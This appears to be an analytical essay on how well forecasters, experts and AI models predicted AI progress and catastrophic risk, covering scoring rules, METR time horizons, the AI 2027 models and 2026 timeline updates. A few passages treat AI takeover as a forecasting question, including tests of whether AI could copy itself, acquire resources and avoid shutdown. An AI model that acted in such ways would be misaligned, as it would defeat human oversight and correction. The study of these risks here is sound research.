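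By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did no better than predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both methods do well on such questions.

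The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant, which would place it in about the top sixth of the group. Although the participants were well informed and had argued for months, there was only weak evidence that their median beat a forecast of "no change" on these questions, and no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend.

The superforecasters did worse than the specialists on AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

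| Measure of AI progress | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, so their Brier scores on the question are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. Both are very poor, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

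The logarithmic rule, another common way to score probabilities, penalises a forecaster by −ln(p), where p is the probability they gave to what happened. A perfect forecast again scores 0, but the penalty has no upper limit. The superforecasters score 3.77 and the specialists 2.45, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.69.

The two rules differ most when forecasters are nearly certain. If the superforecasters had said 0.023% instead of 2.3%, their Brier score would have risen only slightly, from 0.955 to 0.9995, but their logarithmic score would have risen from 3.77 to 8.38. The logarithmic rule is more informative for rare disasters, because the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

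The gap between two logarithmic scores also shows how far the result should shift our trust. The specialists gave the outcome about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did (8.6/2.3), so a reader who had trusted the groups equally on the speed of AI progress should now favour the specialists by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, which is too strong because the four results share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, and are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

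The forecasts may have been low partly because participants expected modest investment. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters' estimates implied that spending on AI training would grow 6% to 11% a year, while specialists' estimates implied 6% to 20%. The research group Epoch AI had estimated 34% to 91%.

The specialists' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology. Making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate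 about climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or they may have been optimistic about whatever they worked on and happened to be right about AI.

### Accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk

Participants who were more accurate on the 38 short-range questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk in 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-range scores to judge whose long-range estimates deserve more trust.

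This is not strong evidence that skill and views on risk are unrelated. A score from 38 questions, many of them easy, is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern about AI were 0.3, and the correlation between skill and scores on these questions were 0.5. The correlation between scores and concern would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.15 would be easy to miss.

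Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret. A forecast of extinction depends on how fast AI improves, whether it turns against people, and whether people could stop it. The resolved questions tested only the first. In Carlsmith's six-premise argument, the Olympiad result is a reason to raise the 65% probability of powerful AI by 2070, but it has little bearing on the 40% chance that humanity loses control after a trillion-dollar disaster.

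Waiting for the century to end would not settle the matter either. The institute's later study of worried and sceptical forecasters ended with medians of 20% and 0.12% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, the sceptics will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the worried group 80%. The ratio is

0.9988/0.8 = 1.25.

After a century of survival, someone who trusted the two views equally in 2023 should put the sceptics' chance of being right at 56%. The result of one mathematics competition distinguished between superforecasters and specialists three times as strongly as a century of survival would distinguish between these two groups. If the worried group's risk were spread evenly over the period, surviving until 2030 would shift the odds towards the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.02. A catastrophe would shift the odds towards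 the worried group by a factor of 167, but too late to be useful.

### Looking for evidence that would change minds

Because survival is such weak evidence, the 22 forecasters in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, looked for earlier signs. They proposed "cruxes", which are questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would change someone's estimate of the long-range risk. They also estimated the risk under each possible answer.

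A worried participant might put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and see a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. The question would be a good crux if a yes lowered their estimate to 6.2% and a no raised it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two revised estimates must average out to the present one: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. A participant whose numbers fail this test has made a mistake.

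One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said a demonstration would shift their views, and the worried group would be reassured if years passed without one. But by the participants' own numbers, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap between a sceptic and a worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, averaged over both possible answers. One of those answers could narrow it by more.

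Most other cruxes mattered to only one side. The worried group cared about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group thought AI's near-term economic effects would reveal much. Both expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This is sensible if the peers have seen new evidence, but circular if everyone is waiting for others to change their minds first.

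The groups were closer on some larger questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

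Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the dispute is about timing. The thousand-year question only partly supports this, because it differed in the harms it listed as well as the period it covered. The sceptics may have been agreeing more about misery than about extinction. The participants were also few and carefully chosen. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the worried group.

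Forecasters may disagree less about policy than about probabilities. Several sceptics described their own estimates as far too high for comfort, and one thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

### The expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has also run a larger panel that answers new questions every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as computer scientists, economists and technologists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. In surveys in 2026, the institute asked the panel about the same kind of AI catastrophe as in the 2022 tournament, one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

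The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which experts estimated the risk under two scenarios for AI progress to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts also gave an overall estimate, which appears with forecasts by AI models in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

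| Median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022. Opinion may have changed, but the two groups were also different people recruited in different ways, so estimates of what experts think depend a good deal on who recruits them.

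The wording of the questions can also mislead. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that one question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, but the report presented the answers as the probabilities of the events. The institute corrected this. A later question similarly asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047.

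The superforecasters were therefore no longer the more cautious group about AI's abilities. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, panellists twice rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology as important as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters became accurate by changing their minds as evidence came in, though in this case they were catching up.

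So far most of the panel's forecasts of AI's abilities have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several of them with the results. Todd, who is on the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. The panel's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks about three hours long 80% of the time, and a model had exceeded that by May.

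The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

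Todd chose which forecasts to review, so his selection may exaggerate the pattern. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. But his results agree with those of the 2022 tournament, whose organisers fixed the questions in advance. Leaders of AI companies did better than most in his comparison, although they were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18 months.

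Forecasters who misjudged the speed of progress may still be right about the danger. Because the panel estimated the risk separately for rapid and slow progress, a reader can use the track record to correct the forecast of speed, which outcomes have tested, and leave the estimates of danger unchanged. Suppose someone thought rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress 75%. The experts' estimates for 2100, 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow, would then give a risk of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If that person raises the chance of rapid progress to 60% because of the recent record, the risk becomes 6.8%. This calculation leaves out the middle ground between the two scenarios, and the 2% and 10% remain untested opinions.

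### AI models as forecasters

AI models now also have track records on short-range forecasts. In July 2026 one model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test of forecasting accuracy. In a contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) calls the 0.26-point gap far too small to rule out chance.

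The AI models' estimate of a 12.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 has the same weakness as a superforecaster's estimate. The models' short-range record is about as good, but nobody has scored them on anything like a catastrophe. They also learned from what people have written, including the debate about AI risk, so their estimate is not independent of the human ones. Taking the median of four models does little to fix a bias they share. The models also did not agree closely, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

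Smaller disasters may be a better test of both human and AI forecasters. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Forecasters could also predict how many such events there will be, what will cause them and how quickly people will contain them. Their scores would then measure how well they predict both the harm AI does and how people respond to it, which no tournament has yet tested.

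## Forecasting AI progress with trend lines and with simulations

Forecasters can check predictions of AI abilities much sooner than predictions of catastrophe, and can often see within a year or two whether they were on track. Since 2020 they have used straight lines on a chart, three-parameter formulas, and simulations with dozens of parameters to try to predict when AI will reach a few milestones.

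### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started with several guesses at the computation needed to train an AI system comparable to a human brain. One of the lowest was the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, and the highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. She then projected the price of computing, developers' spending and improvements in algorithms to find the year when someone could afford the training. Her median was 2050, according to a review of such forecasts in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

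Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that we cannot infer how much computation an AI system will need from how much a brain uses if the two work differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also pointed to earlier failures of this approach. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing speed to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

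Yudkowsky was right that no known law connects the two quantities. But according to the review, brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. The assumed growth rates caused at least as much error as the comparison with the brain. Davidson later built a model that took its computing requirement from Cotra's method and added the effect of AI speeding up research, which gave a forecast of 2040. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

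### METR's time horizons

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from the measured performance of AI systems instead of relying on comparisons with the brain. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A stricter version uses 80%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

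If the horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, then after t months it is H × 2^(t/d). The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, and METR's fit to all models since 2019 gave a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours, 20 months later in November 2026. METR had also noticed that growth seemed faster from 2024 onwards. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would reach 2^(20/4), or 32 hours, by the same date.

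In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The faster trend line was therefore much closer than the slower one, which was too low by a factor of almost four.

It had not been obvious whether to extrapolate the longer trend or the faster recent one. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's update of early 2026, points out that only six data points had supported the faster trend at first. A longer fitting window includes more data, so chance affects the estimated slope less, but the forecast is biased if the pace has really changed. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. There was also a causal argument for expecting the old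 pace to return. Developers had recently expanded reinforcement learning, a training method in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success, and they could not keep expanding it so quickly. That argument was sensible, but the slowdown had not come by November 2026.

The fitting window matters just as much for the next forecast. Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings. Models would reach 2,000 hours in about September 2028 at the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, and in mid-2030 at seven months per doubling.

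### What the horizon measures

METR has also changed its tasks. In early 2026 it added longer ones and removed some that were flawed, and its estimate of the growth rate went up. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer. METR needed these because tasks that take a few hours cannot measure a 27-hour horizon. But some of the increase from one hour to 27 hours may come from the change in tasks rather than from better models, so the result is not a clean test of the trend lines people drew in March 2025.

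Errors in the human times affect forecasts less than one might expect. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at the current pace would shift a forecast date by about four months.

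An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope of the trend line. METR may have used more skilled people for its longer tasks. If they work twice as fast as the people who did the short ones, a task that should count as 40 hours counts as 20, and horizons are growing faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

A more serious question is whether success on these tasks carries over to research. A computer can check the answers to the tasks behind the headline trend, but METR also tried tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

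Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures for tasks their own staff gave to AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag behind the benchmark by five doublings, or about 18 months. But Naam reports that the gap widened between June and October 2026, which would mean the two are growing at different rates. His METR figures are reconstructed from the models' scores on other tests, so part of the ratio may be error. Even so, METR's trend line has been better at predicting future METR results than at showing how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

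### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, along with a quantitative timeline model. When the group began the project, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that by publication 2027 was still his single most likely year for an "intelligence explosion", but his median had moved to 2028. Most of his colleagues expected one later.

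The model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that could do the work of an AI company's best programmers 30 times as fast and in many copies. Its simpler version started from METR's 80% horizon, which was then 15 minutes, and extended it until it was long enough for such a coder. Most of the numbers came from two forecasters, Eli Lifland, who thought the horizon would have to reach ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic, who thought six weeks would be enough. Each gave about a 40% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, and about a 40% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The model then moved the arrival date still earlier to account for AI helping with the research.

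A physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the code and objected most strongly to the second curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon in less than four years from any starting point. The table shows how long it takes to reach ten working years (20,000 hours), leaving out any speed-up from AI's help with research.

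| Time for each doubling | Starting from 15 minutes | Starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4.5 months | 73 months | 234 months |
| 4.5 months, then 10% less each time | 37 months | 45 months |

On the second curve, AI systems 60 billion times less capable by this measure would reach the goal only eight months later. Because the forecast hardly depends on what AI can do today, data on current capabilities give it little support. The 10% figure had an enormous effect on the forecast, but the original model gave it no margin of error.

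titotal also ran the formula for AI's help with research backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up was 3% to 30%. This was a cheap test that the modellers could have done themselves.

The data could not determine the shape of the curve. METR's record had 11 points, while titotal counted six parameters in a simplified version of the model and nine or more in the full one. He fitted two curves with three parameters each to the 11 points, and both matched closely. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale, that put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. This problem is more basic than overfitting, because even a curve that correctly captures the past may be one of many that do.

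The AI Futures Project preferred a second version of its model, which began with a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks. titotal found that the simulation did not use this curve and that the forecasters had entered the date themselves. Lifland replied that they had taken the curve into account when choosing the date. He had checked titotal's article for errors before publication, and he accepted several of its points. He dropped one of the arguments for the faster curve, added a margin of error to the 10% and agreed that a widely shared graph did not show the model's real output.

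The group still defends faster-than-exponential growth. If AI systems will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some date, but an exponential curve stays finite at every date. The argument is reasonable for the curve's eventual shape, though it depends on how one defines the horizon for tasks that people often fail. It doesn't justify choosing 10% over 2%, or expecting the curve to bend this decade.

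### Thirty-three parameters and eight

In December 2025 the group replaced its model with the AI Futures Model. The first of its three stages ends with an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The third simulates how fast such systems would improve themselves. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of the parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

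With Lifland's middle settings, the new model forecast the superhuman coder for December 2031, about five years later than the comparable old version. Observed progress explained only about 0.6 years of the change. Most of the rest came from corrections and additions to the model. The old version had left out diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research effort permanently doubled the rate of improvement. It also miscalculated how much AI would help with research in the years before the milestone. Both mistakes made the forecast earlier, and thousands of simulation runs could not reveal them because every run contained them.

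Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, had found the new model hard to understand. In February 2026 he published a smaller one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. By his count the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters, and his had eight. It has two main equations. The first is

S′ = (L/(1 − f))ᵃ × Cᵏ × S¹⁻ᵇ.

S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is how fast it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so each of those tasks gets L/(1 − f) people. If AI can do 99% of tasks, the remaining 1% gets 100 times as much human attention. But research also needs computing power for experiments, so Kwa sets *a*, the exponent on human attention, to a small value. If *a* is 0.2, a hundredfold increase in attention makes research only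 2.5 times as fast. The exponent *b* describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. When software is ten times as efficient, keeping the same percentage growth takes twice as much research if *b* is 0.3 and ten times as much if *b* is 1.

The second equation gives the share of tasks that AI can do:

f = 1/(1 + (E/(C × S))ᵛ).

C × S is "effective compute", computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows. To go from automating 50% of tasks to 99%, effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa thought 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor could be anywhere from about 1,000 to about 240 million.

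Kwa assumed that software was becoming five times as efficient each year and that computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, a thousandfold increase takes 2.7 years and a 240-million-fold increase takes 7.5 years. If AI could already do half of research tasks in January 2026, it would reach 99% in late 2028 if that required the smaller increase, and in mid-2033 if it required the larger one. Kwa thought the starting share was between 25% and 50%. Using the middle of that range and the middle of his range for 1/v, the same calculation has AI reaching 99% in autumn 2031.

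His full simulation gave a median in 2032. The rough sum comes close because the effects it leaves out partly offset each other. Automation speeds up research, but improvements become harder to find and computing power grows more slowly after 2029.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, too, few of the parameters mattered much. He varied each one in turn while drawing the others at random from their ranges. Only b and 1/v moved the predicted date substantially. Setting b at 0.9 delayed the median to 2034, and varying 1/v pushed the median past 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6. The balance between labour and computing power mattered little because both were growing fast. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. That conclusion is too strong, because whether progress will stall is one of the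 main things a forecaster would want to know, and because he chose the ranges by asking people and borrowing from other models.

The larger model depends heavily on a single parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa reports that changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In the earlier example, getting from 15 minutes to ten working years took 37 months when each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and 73 months when they all took the same time; it would take 168 months if each took 10% more. METR's data are not yet sufficient to distinguish these possibilities with any confidence. Kwa therefore left time horizons out and assumed that growth would not be faster than exponential.

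He would have liked to test his model on data from before 2026, but doubts this is feasible. AI did very little AI research before 2025, so the older data contain almost no trace of the effect the model is meant to predict. A model could fit the years 2019 to 2024 perfectly and still be badly wrong about automation. Cutting the parameters from 33 to eight makes the guesses easier to see and dispute, but does not help with this problem.

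Kwa built his model from the same ideas as the larger one, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. The agreement does suggest that 25 of the larger model's parameters add little to a forecast of when AI will automate research. Those parameters may still help estimate how fast AI would improve after automation is complete. The larger model tries to estimate this, but Kwa's cannot because it does not treat research taste as a separate skill.

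### Extrapolating a speed-up

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted an even simpler method alongside its simulation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these doublings take 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

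The present uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Months to the automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
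| Present uplift 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 |
| Present uplift 4 instead of 2 | 13 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Target uplift 32 instead of 20 | 25 |

Of the three, the target sounds the most speculative but matters least. The present uplift matters most, and researchers could in principle measure it now. This is an advantage over the time-horizon method, where Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the target by a factor of about 80.

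The doubling time is a weaker point, because Lifland and colleagues took it partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which average reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The doubling time is still right if staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, but too short if their exaggeration grew as the models improved. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the wording was flawed and people generally struggle to judge how much AI helps them.

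Lifland and colleagues also forecast the automated coder's arrival from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. They were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates, but the same few people had chosen the parameters each time, and they acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The story in *AI 2027* included many specific predictions, which gave the group another way to check its forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story. By August they had raised their estimate to 70% to 90%.

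The average combined very different results. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a programming benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. AI's contribution to research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. Averaging within categories first gave an overall figure between 58% and 66%, while a plain average of all the predictions gave 75%.

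METR's 80% time horizon was compared with two forecasts. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that reached the milestone on the story's schedule, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the group's public graph, which contained an error. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the model, because the graph showed four hours by the end of that year. The commenter was right about the graph, but the model had not predicted four hours.

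The figure of 1.04 does not resolve titotal's objections. Several of his six curves were still close together at the end of 2025, so one year of accurate forecasting could not show which was right. Forecasts of this kind are generally hard to grade because the curves separate only as the important dates approach.

### The November revision

On 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research there. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

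The estimate is imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central calculation as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with other methods of analysis giving results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the central figure to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

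Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly what attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The table shows how their median forecasts changed over the year. The milestone in the last row is harder to reach than the one in the other rows.

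| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast in the other direction, toward later dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that his median for artificial general intelligence was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February and the end of 2029 by August. Swings of this size within two years suggest that each forecast deserved a wide margin of error. The April revision came mostly from new data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasters had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time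 from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and that a new Anthropic model had impressed them.

In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three, Lifland and colleagues' simulation had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They then kept only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the median date was later.

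Discarding runs that don't fit is a legitimate way to learn from data, provided that the model is sound. But the surprise is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose someone had been 80% confident in it, and thought that so large a speed-up had a 4% chance if the model was sound and a 20% chance if it was seriously wrong. After seeing the speed-up, they should be only 44% confident in it:

(0.8 × 0.04)/(0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.032/0.072 = 44%.

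The remaining runs also come from the extreme end of the forecasters' guesses, where the forecasters had probably thought least about whether the parameter values made sense together.

Besides running the simulation, Lifland and colleagues extended several simple trends, such as the improvement in models' research taste and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. These gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The latest came from extending the uplift that staff report, which is close to the method that had given May 2028 for the automated coder in August. The results of this simplest method had therefore changed less than those of the simulation, which had previously implied that such a speed-up was very unlikely and now gave the earliest date of all.

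All these results depend heavily on one company's models and staff. If AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up, but the right overall figure is 1.4, not 1.9, then AI multiplies the pace of progress by only about 1.3. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself.

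### An allowance for unknown errors

Lifland's own forecasts were later than his models' dates. The *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his median was 2030 because he suspected the model contained mistakes he had not found. In December 2025, the new model gave late 2030 for the automated coder, and he set his own median at mid-2032, partly to allow for unknown errors and partly because AI developers might run short of training data.

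At that point he thought experience had supported his first adjustment. The group had found real mistakes in the old model, and correcting them moved the forecast later. This was good evidence that the old model had been unreliable, but weaker evidence that 2030 was the better date, because he could not yet compare either forecast with when a superhuman coder actually arrived.

Evidence since then suggests the opposite. The December model had errors too, but it seems to have underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, then the forecast of late 2030 for an automated coder, an easier milestone, was too late, and adding a year and a half made it less accurate. If none arrives by the end of 2027, his caution will look much more justified.

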